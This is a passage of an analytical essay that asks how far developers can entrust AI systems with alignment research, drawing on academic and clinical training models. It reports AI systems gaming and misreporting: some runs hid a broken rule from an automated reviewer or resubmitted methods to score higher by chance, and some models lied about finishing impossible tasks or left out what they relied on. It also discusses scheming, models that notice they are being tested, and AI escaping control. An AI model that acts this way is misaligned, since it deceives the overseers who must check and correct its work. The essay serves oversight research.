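Ten Cate and colleagues say that designing and presenting a new therapy protocol can be an EPA, but conducting a literature review can't, because it is hard to imagine a time when a trainee was forbidden to do one unsupervised. Supervisors can entrust a task only if they could have withheld permission to do it alone. This rules out more of research than one might expect, including reading, thinking up hypotheses and discussing them with colleagues, which Ruth could do freely from her first day.

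Other parts of her work do fit the clinical model. Her advisor could decide separately when she may use the electron microscope alone, run a reaction that might explode, analyze data without anyone rechecking the code, order expensive materials, or submit a paper. Each task has a recognizable end, and somebody would notice many of the possible mistakes within days or weeks. Designing a control also fits fairly well. Her advisor could compare her design with his own a dozen times in a year and stop checking her routine designs once she no longer missed things.

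Ten Cate and colleagues treat habits like knowing when to stop or ask for help as conditions for entrusting someone with other activities, rather than as separate tasks to entrust. By that standard, an advisor could refuse to let Ruth run the microscope project alone because she had struggled for six weeks without asking for help, even if her images were excellent.

Choosing the research question is the hardest case. The first activity on the Iranian list comes close, but it starts from a need in an educational system, whereas Ruth may have to decide which of a hundred gaps in chemistry matters. Anybody can propose a question, so proposing one isn't an EPA by ten Cate's test. But an advisor can decide whether Ruth may commit a laboratory's money and people to a question, and he could give her that authority in steps. At first she would need his approval, later she would only have to tell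 him what she had chosen, and eventually she would choose alone.

It is hard to gather the evidence for moving Ruth from one step to the next. The colonoscopy trainees needed up to 500 attempts, each with a result the same day. If Ruth chooses one major question every two years, 500 attempts would take her a thousand years, and the result of each would stay in dispute for years.

Her advisor could observe more attempts by making each one smaller. He might give her three months and $5,000 to spend on any question she liked, and increase both if she used them well. A poor choice would waste little time or money, and he would see how she chose, what she rejected and whether she dropped a failing idea. But questions that someone can settle in three months are a biased sample of research questions, and a student who picks them well may still have no idea which problem is worth ten years of work.

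## How good is AI research judgment so far, and how can it be tested?

A developer could have copies of an AI system choose 500 major research questions in an afternoon, a task that would take Ruth a thousand years. An overseer can therefore see far more of an AI system's choices than an advisor sees of a student's. But somebody still has to work out which choices were good, and if a question's importance takes ten years to emerge, it will take about that long whether a person or an AI chose it.

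### What developers would hand over

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, wasn't sure people could solve the alignment problem by themselves. In *Alignment MVP* he proposed the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that does its job.) The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas in parallel.

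Leike's plan depends on people recognizing good research. He found it much easier to tell whether an idea was promising than to come up with one, and he wondered how good the best of a million machine-generated ideas would be. He also argued that if people can't recognize a good proposal even with AI help, they will fail to adopt good proposals from humans too.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because searching a million ideas takes a much better judge than assessing a colleague's. Suppose one in 1,000 machine-generated ideas is good, and a judge accepts every good idea and 1 percent of the bad ones. Out of a million ideas, she would accept 1,000 good ones and 9,990 bad ones, so about nine in ten of her choices would be bad. If the same judge assessed a colleague whose ideas were good half the time, 99 percent of her choices would be good.

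In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike divided research into two parts. The first is designing and running experiments, which he expected AI developers to automate anyway. The second includes choosing a research direction and deciding what to do after each result, and alignment researchers would have to work out how to automate it. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* says that having AI systems help align their successors is now a central part of both Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's plans, but raises the concern that the companies may not do it when the time comes.

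### Which alignment research people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith adopts Leike's term "alignment MVP" but sets a higher bar. His alignment MVP must be able to safely do alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He sorts research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it.

| Kind of research | Example from alignment | How people evaluate it |
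|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Making a model agree less often with users' mistaken beliefs | They look at the score |
| Normal science | Working out which parts of a model produce a behavior | They test its predictions with more experiments |
| Conceptual research | Identifying a new way that AI could become dangerous | They think and argue about it |

Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal proofs help much in evaluating it. Normal science also takes a lot of thought, but a later experiment can show that the thought was wrong. He considers people's record of judging conceptual research fairly weak, since philosophers and forecasters of the distant future often disagree indefinitely. Alignment researchers also disagree about one another's work, so a developer who wants an AI as good as the top experts first has to decide who those experts are.

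In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute draw a slightly different distinction, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree about it, as with proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, which almost anyone can do. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment of the results is systematically flawed.

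Suppose a developer wants to know whether a powerful new system will behave honestly when it could do serious harm. The developer can't safely test this directly, so researchers test the system's honesty in artificial situations. Running those tests is a largely crisp task. Judging how much the results reveal about its behavior in the dangerous situation is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, and so is combining ten such results that may all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

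Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because he thinks most of the research needed to build an alignment MVP is empirical, and people have long evaluated empirical science fairly well. Developers could automate this empirical research first and use it to improve how they evaluate the rest. Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic. They point out that physicists widely believed an invisible medium carried light waves until experiments corrected them. In alignment, a developer may release a dangerous system before anyone finds a similar mistake. The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can learn from safe experiments on today's systems about dangerous situations that nobody can test.

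The division of work between people and AI systems would also change over time. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage in which AI systems improve scores, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and judge the evidence. Later, AI systems would invent the methods and the measures of success, and increasingly write the overall safety assessment. People would then evaluate the results, much as a funding body evaluates what came of its grants. Even the early stage requires some judgment from AI systems, since a system that searches a model for bad behavior has to decide which behaviors to look for.

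### Tests a developer could run first

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, discusses how a developer might test AI systems before letting them do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. It suggests that a reasonable target is judgment about as good as that of top human safety researchers. The table lists its main tests and a weakness of each.

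| Test | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research in a field that people understand better, such as string theory | Whether the system makes progress alone where people can check the answer | Hard to set up, and the field may differ from alignment |
| Work test on real alignment tasks | How the system does the actual job | People can judge only the parts they can check |
| Interview, exam or benchmark | One ability or decision, cheaply | A score doesn't show how good the system's research would be |
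| Unpublished research as a hidden answer key | Whether the system can reach or improve on conclusions it has never read | The conclusions may be wrong |
| Training with weaker and stronger oversight | Whether good work depends on how well people can check it | Someone must extrapolate to tasks nobody can check |

Redwood Research thinks tests in other fields would be the most thorough. A system that has read about a discovery can repeat it without being able to make it itself, so the developer would have to keep the later literature out of its training data. In the extreme case, the developer would train a new system only on text from before a certain date. Such a test could show whether a system can make progress in a young, confused field, but it would show less about whether the system makes sensible strategic decisions, which are harder to test against history.

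Unpublished work can be used to test AI systems on some conceptual research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which are both concerned with risks from advanced AI, have such work, and Redwood Research suggests asking AI systems to reproduce or improve on it. Reaching the same conclusion would be good evidence that a system can follow a difficult line of thought unaided. If the system reaches a different conclusion, someone has to decide which is right, and the researchers who did the original work are not neutral.

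A developer could use the last two years of alignment research as an answer key by leaving that research out of a system's training data and asking the system to make progress from there. A newly trained system has no track record like the ten years of work an employer can review for Ruth, and this test would partly make up for that. Each test would be expensive, so a developer could run only a few.

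Bowkis and colleagues propose smaller tests that use the records of finished projects. A system would receive the notes, code and meeting minutes up to some point and continue from there, and researchers would compare it with people doing the same. For example, it might get Ruth's notebook up to the day when heating restored half of the catalyst's activity. Researchers could then check whether it proposes heating a fresh sample and whether it asks a microscopist for help.

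One such decision proves little, but researchers could collect 50 from different laboratories and, for each one, ask experts to choose the better proposal without knowing which came from a person. If the AI system and the people were equally good, the experts would prefer the system's proposal about 25 times, and they would prefer it 33 times or more by luck in only about one such test in 60. The test would measure several parts of research judgment, although the experts' own taste would limit what it could show about the hardest choices.

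A system may learn to do good research or to do whatever its graders approve of, and the two look the same wherever the graders are right. To tell which it has learned, a developer could vary the quality of oversight by training three copies whose graders spend one, four and sixteen hours on each piece of work. A panel could then spend a month on a sample from each copy. If the panel judged 70 percent of the work sound in all three cases, the system's quality would not seem to depend much on the graders. If it judged 40, 55 and 70 percent sound as grading time increased, the developer should expect worse results on tasks that are too hard for any grader.

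Redwood Research would like to plot such results on a graph and extend the line to harder and longer tasks, but expects the real data to be messier. Task length may be easier to deal with than difficulty. An AI system that works 50 times as fast as a person can do about five years' worth of work in five weeks, so a developer would have time to run a long trial. But in some fields, people would need months or years to check the system's work.

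All of this assumes that the developer has separately ruled out scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming system would have reason to do well in every test and behave differently afterwards. Redwood Research also assumes that nobody has tampered with the training data and that systems don't behave differently just because they can tell they are being tested. Even under these assumptions, it doesn't expect behavioral tests to provide high assurance. The tests are better at revealing that a well-meaning system isn't good enough than at detecting a deceptive one.

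### Ten alignment failures and a score to improve

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran what amounts to a work test on the "number go up" kind of alignment research. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior that researchers already know how to measure, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three have ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

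Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to train each failure out of a small model. A copy would read the earlier results, including those from the other copies, rank a few possible methods and write a short paper on its top choice before testing it. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

The score on one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

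(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. If a model goes from 0.4 to 0.7 and a perfect score is 1, the method has closed half the gap. For each failure, they combined the results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap gets 0.4, although the ordinary average is 0.57, so it ranks below a method that closes half the gap on all three. If any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero. This discourages a system from exploiting one easy benchmark. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

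Scores rose on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the AI researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for more testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, those methods did better than no training on almost every failure. When the AI researchers had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to new situations, so it mattered that people had chosen several good benchmarks.

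Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each copy of the AI system cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. Eight hours of a person's work, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, cost $1,200.

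Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, whereas the AI researchers produced about 150 scored methods per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. A person whose idea fixed two benchmarks but missed the third would have scored zero, but might have noticed the problem after a single trial run.

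Picking the best of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose all the methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 150 will then look about 0.13 better than it is, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, will look only 0.05 better. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI systems can supply promising methods in quantities that people can't match, and that people can then refine those methods. That conclusion is fair, but it is much narrower than the claim that the systems have better judgment.

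In another experiment, 30 AI runs each started from one of the human ideas and 30 chose their own direction. Those that started from a human idea did no better. Chen and colleagues suggest that current systems may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But both groups had read the same human literature, and people had already decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. The experiment shows that one extra idea from a person who gives no further guidance helps little, which might also be true for a human team.

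Chen and colleagues also found cheating in about 38 (2.4 percent) of the 1,601 runs they monitored, and excluded those runs. Some of the AIs resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a broken rule from an automated reviewer so that it would approve their code. Nobody knows how many more runs included undetected cheating. A supervisor who found that a doctoral student had hidden a broken rule even once would hesitate to let her work alone.

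### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, a more open task. They had it try to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The papers' original authors then graded what it wrote as if they were reviewing for the conference.

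Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. It resembles a test with a hidden answer key, except that the authors judge the quality of the research instead of checking its answers against the key. The AI system can't look up the findings, and the authors have spent months on the same question.

The alternative is to submit machine-written papers to a conference and see whether the reviewers accept them. An AI-written paper passed the threshold for a conference workshop in 2025, but acceptance decisions at workshops and conferences are noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected roughly half the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each of 20 weak papers has a 15 percent chance of getting in by luck, there is a 96 percent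 chance that at least one will.

The original authors rejected both AI-written papers. One got 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6, and both reviewers were confident. The AI system did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like the authors' own, but it lacked much of what makes up research judgment. Kirgis and colleagues supplied the questions, so the test doesn't show whether the system could have chosen a good one.

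It designed poor tests. It rejected its own hypotheses after trying them on small datasets that it had made up or selected by hand, and then presented these negative results as real findings. When a small experiment finds no effect, that is only weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. Suppose an effect has a 50 percent chance of existing. If it exists, the experiment has a 20 percent chance of detecting it, and if it doesn't, the experiment has a 5 percent chance of a false positive. A negative result then lowers the chance that the effect exists only to 46 percent.

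It also gave up too soon. In both runs, it dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten of the 144 hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. It finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, even though the papers had not met its own standard.

Kirgis and colleagues had told the AI to get reviews from other AI tools, and those reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later noticed. The AI's own review process never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The AI mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on, much like a student who agrees with an advisor's every objection but doesn't change the work.

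Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. This probably didn't decide the outcome, since the AI reviewers didn't recommend accepting the papers either. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the two questions when run in OpenAI's own software. The original authors had worked for months, so the result doesn't show how an able doctoral student would have done in six days.

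Developers have released stronger models since the test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with some of them. The failures may not last. Poor use of time and money, for instance, looks easier to fix than poor judgment about what would settle a question.

### Why the same model did well once and badly once

Claude Opus 4.8 beat experienced researchers' ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues but produced two clear rejections in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is that Chen and colleagues gave it a benchmark score after every attempt, so it didn't have to know which of its 150 methods was good. In the other study, it had to decide for itself whether an approach was working.

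The studies also used different software and subjects, and it is easier to beat an untrained model than to satisfy reviewers at a leading conference. But the explanation fits Carlsmith's division, and it would be fairly easy to test. Chen and colleagues could have the AI system commit to one method for each failure before seeing any scores, then compare those methods with the human ideas, so that both sides get a single attempt.

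Researchers could also test whether the system's rankings predict how well methods perform. Each copy of the system ranked several methods and tried only the top one, so nobody knows how the others would have done. Funders have the same problem with rejected grant applications, but here trying each rejected method would take only about half an hour of computing. If the top-ranked methods did much better than the rejected ones, the system would have shown some ability to choose between research ideas, whereas no difference would mean that it succeeded by trying many things.

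Even that would only test how well an AI system chooses methods for a problem that somebody else had picked and made measurable. Neither study tested whether an AI system can decide which alignment problem deserves the next year of work, or judge whether the evidence is strong enough to justify releasing a new model.

### How the companies grade themselves

OpenAI has publicly said that it aims to automate its own research, first with an automated research intern and then with an automated AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028. The titles sound like academic ranks, but a company that awards them to its own systems acts as both advisor and examiner, since it develops the systems and also decides whether they qualify.

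Anthropic has surveyed its staff about their use of its models and discusses the survey in the document describing Claude Opus 4.6. Bowkis and colleagues mention such surveys as one way a company might informally combine its evidence that a system is safe. Staff who use a system every day may know it well, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

Outsiders can find it hard to check individual claims too. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks, but did not mention it in the 81-page document describing the system.

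A company can report what its AI systems can do, or how much of its research they lead. Outsiders could in principle test the systems' abilities on new tasks. The share of research they lead, like last authorship on a scientific paper, shows authority more than judgment. That share could also rise because a system runs many minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

An outside body could learn more by randomly sampling the projects an AI system led and having experts review them alongside projects people led, without knowing which were which. The sample would need to include projects the company abandoned, since a system that starts ten bad projects for every good one may look excellent to anyone who sees only the finished work.

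## Is academic training or clinical entrustment the closer model for relying on AI alignment researchers?

Suppose a developer has an AI system that writes good code and sensible reports, and must decide how much alignment research to let it do without approval. If the developer followed academia, it would judge a large sample of the system's work and then let the system run a whole research program, as a university and a funder did with Ruth. If the developer followed medicine, it would hand over one activity at a time and be ready to take any of them back.

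Nobody seems to have fully compared academic training and clinical entrustment as models for relying on AI alignment researchers, so the case for each is partly inferred from how it works with people. There is also an argument that neither fits.

### The case for academia

A developer ultimately wants to let AI researchers choose research questions and interpret evidence, as Ruth can once she is independent. In the later stage of automation, which Bowkis and colleagues liken to grant funding, people steer at a high level, allocate resources and evaluate the results. A funder gives money for a program, reads the results and decides whether to pay for more, without approving each experiment.

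Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, because someone has to judge whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together cover enough ground. NIH's reviewers similarly struggled to agree on whether a question was worth asking.

Research is also hard to divide into separate activities. Even in a seemingly contained task like red teaming, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, the system doing it has to decide how to build the test environment, how to interpret the model's behavior and how to present the findings. Bowkis and colleagues point out that these small decisions affect larger ones, such as whether the experiment was valid. A supervisor who entrusts a system with red teaming therefore also entrusts it with a good deal of research judgment. Academic examiners at least try to assess that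 judgment as a whole.

Academia also has long experience of combining different kinds of evidence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you can check the physics or ask who wrote it and how. Most real evaluations do both. Ruth's examiners read her thesis, while her advisor knew how she had produced it. Carlsmith expects evidence about the process to matter more as outputs become harder to check, and a developer would be in that situation.

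However, comparing people to funders describes the job they would have but doesn't show that they could do it well. If NIH funds a disappointing project, it loses some money, and other scientists still check the results before relying on them. If a developer accepts a mistaken safety assessment, it may release a dangerous model, and funders don't normally make decisions like that by reading grant reports.

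### The case for clinical entrustment

Redwood Research describes full deference as trusting AI systems with everything, without safeguards that would still hold if the systems were badly misaligned. A developer could instead defer completely on some tasks and keep safeguards or human judgment on the rest. Redwood Research expects this task-by-task deference to be important well before full deference. For example, if AI systems could be trusted with everything except strategic decisions, people could keep making those decisions until a later system was good enough. Task-by-task deference closely resembles the chart for the imaginary trainee Jones, who works alone on one activity and needs a supervisor in the room for another.

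At least one company has already been handing over work in roughly this way. Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that people wrote most of the team's research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Claude now writes almost all of it. Claude also runs standard evaluations mostly by itself and does most of the transcript reading. Leike expects the change to a fully automated researcher to be continuous, which would let the company adjust its safeguards as it goes. Although he notes that decisions requiring research taste take up a very small fraction of the team's time, those decisions may account for a large share of what can go wrong.

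Medicine's levels of supervision apply fairly well to AI alignment researchers. Carlsmith suggests that people could let automated research proceed, review the work as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem. This resembles a supervisor letting a pediatric fellow hand over a patient and checking the information afterwards. A developer could also limit each permission to one version of a model with one set of tools, because a new version is in some ways like a new trainee.

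The main attraction of the clinical model is that a supervisor can reverse her decision to entrust work, but this may not last. Omar's supervisor can take over because she is the better surgeon and is down the corridor. An AI system that worked 50 times as fast as a person would do more than three months' work in a weekend, and its supervisor would have to understand that work before she could take over.

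Redwood Research wants the AI systems to monitor how well deference is going and to bring people back in if that would be better. But it adds that if people have very little time and the systems are better at the job, letting the systems repair a problem may work better than halting them. In that case, the developer could still withdraw permission but would have no good reason to do so.

Clinical supervisors also depend on mistakes showing quickly. If an AI system chooses an unimportant question or misreads a result, dividing its work into activities will not make the mistake show any sooner. A developer can learn from medicine what a decision to reduce supervision should specify, but not how to get the evidence for that decision.

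### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Academic training and clinical entrustment were both designed for people, and we know roughly what people are like. An employer who gives someone a week's trial can therefore infer a great deal that the trial doesn't test. Redwood Research points out that people are much less familiar with the range of abilities and habits that AI systems have. Developers may also vary these traits during training more widely than they ever vary among humans.

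Leike reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got a passing grade on the research brainstorming interview his team at Anthropic uses, but was also prone to cheating on programming tests. Few human candidates who interview well also cheat, so an interviewer seldom needs to check. Carlsmith similarly says that researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and that such evidence is harder to get about an AI system.

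Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder for people to catch in AI research than in human research. One is that developers train AI systems on human approval. Suppose a system's early work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones. They catch 74 in total, and training teaches the system to avoid these. Its later work still contains the other 26, of which 18 are subtle, and the same reviewers catch only 9. The work has improved, but reviewers now catch about a third of the errors instead of three-quarters, so finding none is weaker evidence that there are none. Human researchers also learn what referees like, so this is a difference of degree.

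AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a system that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could let the model under test work out that it is being tested. A reviewer could easily fix this but might not think to look for it. Models can also detect subtle clues about who wrote a text, so they could recognize a test from wording that looks ordinary to a person.

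Copies of an AI system share their training and therefore many of their errors. If ten studies find a dangerous model safe but all rely on one theory of how models behave, a flaw in the theory could make them all wrong. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they believe the theory too. Using systems from several developers would help somewhat, although those systems learn from much of the same text.

The volume of work makes all this worse, because a system that produces hundreds of papers will make more errors in total and reviewers will feel pressure to read quickly. The developer could have an AI system pick out the few papers that matter most, but Bowkis and colleagues note that people would then have to trust its selection.

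The last reason is that people may be unable to follow the arguments. Methods for aligning systems far more capable than humans may depend on concepts people don't have, or on patterns an AI system found across vast amounts of data. To avoid this, Leike's alignment MVP proposal is to build only a system about as good as people at alignment research, because researchers can read work in their own field. If people could eventually have solved the problem, a system at their level could solve it too.

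This is a reasonable answer while AI systems are at about human level. Leike himself says that many current methods won't work the same way once people can no longer understand what models do. Even work that people can read may be hard to check for omissions. In the comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader pointed out that a researcher can usually verify a gap that an AI system identifies in a paper, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that people automating other fields also have to get good suggestions out of AI systems.

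There is already some evidence that AI systems hide failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures from 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible programming tasks 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about completing such a task in 29 percent of samples. The testers could spot this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but in research often nobody knows whether a task is possible.

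Bowkis and colleagues offer the five reasons as arguments and don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI research compared with human research. The argument about shared errors seems the strongest, because copies of one model plainly have more in common than scientists do. Reviewers may get used to unfamiliar mistakes once they have seen enough of them.

### The lack of safe feedback

Academia can tolerate weak checks on researchers' readiness largely because, in most fields, later work exposes many of the mistakes that reviewers miss, and other people can correct them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this process, because a developer with an overoptimistic assessment could release a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. Medicine can't undo the harm to a patient, but a hospital can learn from it before treating others, whereas people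 might have no chance to apply what they learned if a powerful system escaped human control.

Another reader of Carlsmith's essay contrasted this with research on making AI more capable, where a developer can always recover from a failure and try again. Carlsmith largely agreed, and thinks it very possible that alignment research is inherently harder to automate.

This argument applies much more to some decisions than to others. If an AI system chooses a useless experiment on a small model, the team loses a few days and may well find out why. Relying on feedback becomes dangerous when someone uses results from safe models to decide that a potentially dangerous one is fit for release. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how dangerous such systems are, but even someone who takes the danger very seriously can accept ordinary trial and error for many smaller research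 decisions.

Academia and medicine also normally let the people in charge wait. A hospital can keep Omar under supervision for another year. Redwood Research mostly discusses a developer that has to defer to AIs in a rush, perhaps because less careful rivals are catching up. Such a developer might defer once its best guess was that the alternatives were worse, even if deferring was still extremely risky. This would be like a program director letting Omar operate alone because another hospital was already using worse surgeons. Redwood Research would much rather have more time.

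This comparison leaves aside scheming, which a developer would have to rule out before relying on either model. Universities largely presume good faith, which is why Schön's fraud got as far as it did. Clinical supervisors look for integrity, but they don't expect a trainee to fake it for years.

### What a developer can do with an AI system but not with a person

A developer can study an AI system in some ways that universities and hospitals can't study people. It can give 200 copies of a system the same decision, or change one detail and ask again. Ruth could make her decision about heating a fresh sample only once, because afterwards she knew how it had turned out. Repeated trials let a developer measure how often a system makes a certain mistake instead of relying on an advisor's memory. But 200 runs on one problem mostly show what the system does with that problem, and somebody still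 has to know which decisions were right.

For finished projects, a hidden answer key can provide that knowledge, and it can also test the reviewers. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a plan to give AI safety researchers faulty AI outputs and see whether they notice the flaws. If they missed fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find complex ones easily. The plan's author now thinks it mostly doesn't work in its current form, though something similar might. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them.

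Tests with hidden answers can cover only questions that someone has already settled, and people can plant only the errors they think of. A reviewer may catch every planted error and still miss unfamiliar ones.

A developer can also train copies of a system under weaker and stronger oversight and compare their work, which a university can't do with Ruth. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, if nobody can evaluate performance on a task, nobody can directly measure whether good performance elsewhere carries over to it.

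In *Automation collapse*, Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton raise a more general difficulty. Suppose an AI system invents a new way of training safe models, and people check it only by testing the models it produces. Passing the tests is little evidence that a model is safe unless people have a good reason to believe the tests would catch an unsafe one. But if they have such a reason, they have in effect written their own safety argument, which needs as much scrutiny as any other method people devise.

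People could also read and check the AI system's own explanation of why its method works. Irving and his co-authors think this might be good but warn that it may be hard. They say developers should decide in advance what evidence they will require and who will do the checking. Testing can reduce people's work, but they still have to understand why the tests are adequate.

### A combined scheme for one activity

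The clinical model is better at limiting what a developer hands over, and academia has more experience questioning people about their research decisions. A developer could combine the two approaches for work in which mistakes do little harm and are reasonably easy to notice. One candidate is choosing which interpretability experiments to run. Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model, such as which internal signals appear before it gives a false answer.

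The permission would cover small projects on models the developer already considers safe to study. It would exclude experiments on the developer's newest model, changes to how the developer trains its products, and conclusions about whether a model is fit for release. Nobody appears to have tried this particular scheme, and the amounts in the table are only examples.

| Part of the scheme | What the developer does | Closest precedent |
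|---|---|---|
| Sample project | Has the system choose the next experiment at 30 points in finished projects it has never seen, then plan one new project in full | Thesis |
| Questioning | Asks what the system rejected, what result would change its mind, and what it would do if the facts were different | Viva |
| Supervisors' record | Has two supervisors plan each project separately before they see the system's plan, then records disagreements and serious errors | Observation of a trainee |
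| Limited budget | Allows $2,000 per project and five projects a week | Small first grant |
| Renewal | Ends the permission after six months, or earlier if the model or its tools change | Expiry of clinical permission |
| Withdrawal | Requires approval again after a serious error, and stops the work at once after any deception | Supervisor returning to the room |

Questioning may be more useful with AI systems than with people. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 noticed glaring problems it had failed to mention, but that the model identified them immediately when asked. Still, supervisors shouldn't put much trust in a system's account of its own reasons. Transformer also reports that Anthropic caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaving out key information it had used to produce its answers.

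It would be safer to change a fact and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the system proposes to remove an internal signal and check whether the model stops giving false answers. Supervisors could tell a fresh copy of the system that, in an earlier study, removing any signal of that size had made the model give fewer answers of every kind. A good researcher would then want to remove a random signal for comparison and count the true answers as well as the false ones. If the copy proposes the same experiment as the original, it hasn't understood why the new fact matters, however well it explains itself.

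Supervisors should also have the system write down its plan and reasons before it sees any results. Chen and colleagues froze the short paper on each method before scoring the method, so the AI researcher could not invent a justification afterwards. A separate AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. The same rule would give supervisors a record of what the system expected, which Ruth's advisor would have had to reconstruct from memory.

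For the first 60 projects, or 12 weeks at five projects a week, the system would need approval before it ran anything. If the record was good, the system would then run its chosen experiments without asking, and supervisors would check a random sample afterwards. The weekly limit matters as much as the money because it keeps the volume of work within what two people can properly read. If they fell behind, the system would have to wait.

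The developer should define a serious error in advance, for instance as a plan that would have wasted more than two weeks or led the team to a false conclusion if nobody had stepped in. After one such error, the system would need approval again while supervisors looked for the cause. If it hid a result or tampered with a score, it would lose its permission the same day, however good its record. Either decision would have to apply to every copy, because all the copies of an AI system are likely to share the same weakness, whereas a mistake by Omar is a problem with only one trainee.

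### What 60 projects without a serious error would show

Suppose supervisors check 60 projects and find no serious error. The true error rate may be zero, but it could also be a few percent. If the chance of a serious error in each project is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent projects is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent. For 60 projects it is 4.9 percent, since 0.951^60 is about 0.05. The quick approximation 3 ÷ n gives 5 percent. If supervisors had found one serious error instead of none, the bound would be about 8 percent.

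Whether serious errors in 5 percent of projects are acceptable depends on what the system is allowed to do. That rate may be acceptable for small interpretability projects, since each error wastes a few weeks at most and human researchers also plan bad experiments. It would be far too high for deciding whether a powerful model is safe to release.

To get the bound down to 0.1 percent, supervisors would have to check about 3,000 projects without finding a serious error. If each check took one person a day, the work would take one supervisor more than 12 years, or a team of ten over a year. The system would probably be obsolete by then. Anthropic released new Claude models in May, September and November 2025, according to the dates Leike gives, and one version's record isn't automatically evidence about the next.

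The calculation also generously assumes that the projects are independent, but a system with one mistaken belief may get every project that depends on that belief wrong. If the 60 projects form 12 groups of five, and the projects in each group always succeed or fail together, the developer has only 12 independent observations, and the bound rises from 5 percent to 22 percent.

It also assumes that supervisors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the bound for 60 independent projects roughly doubles, to 10 percent. Planting known errors among the projects would help estimate the share that supervisors notice, but the estimate would be too high if the system's own errors were harder to spot than the planted ones.

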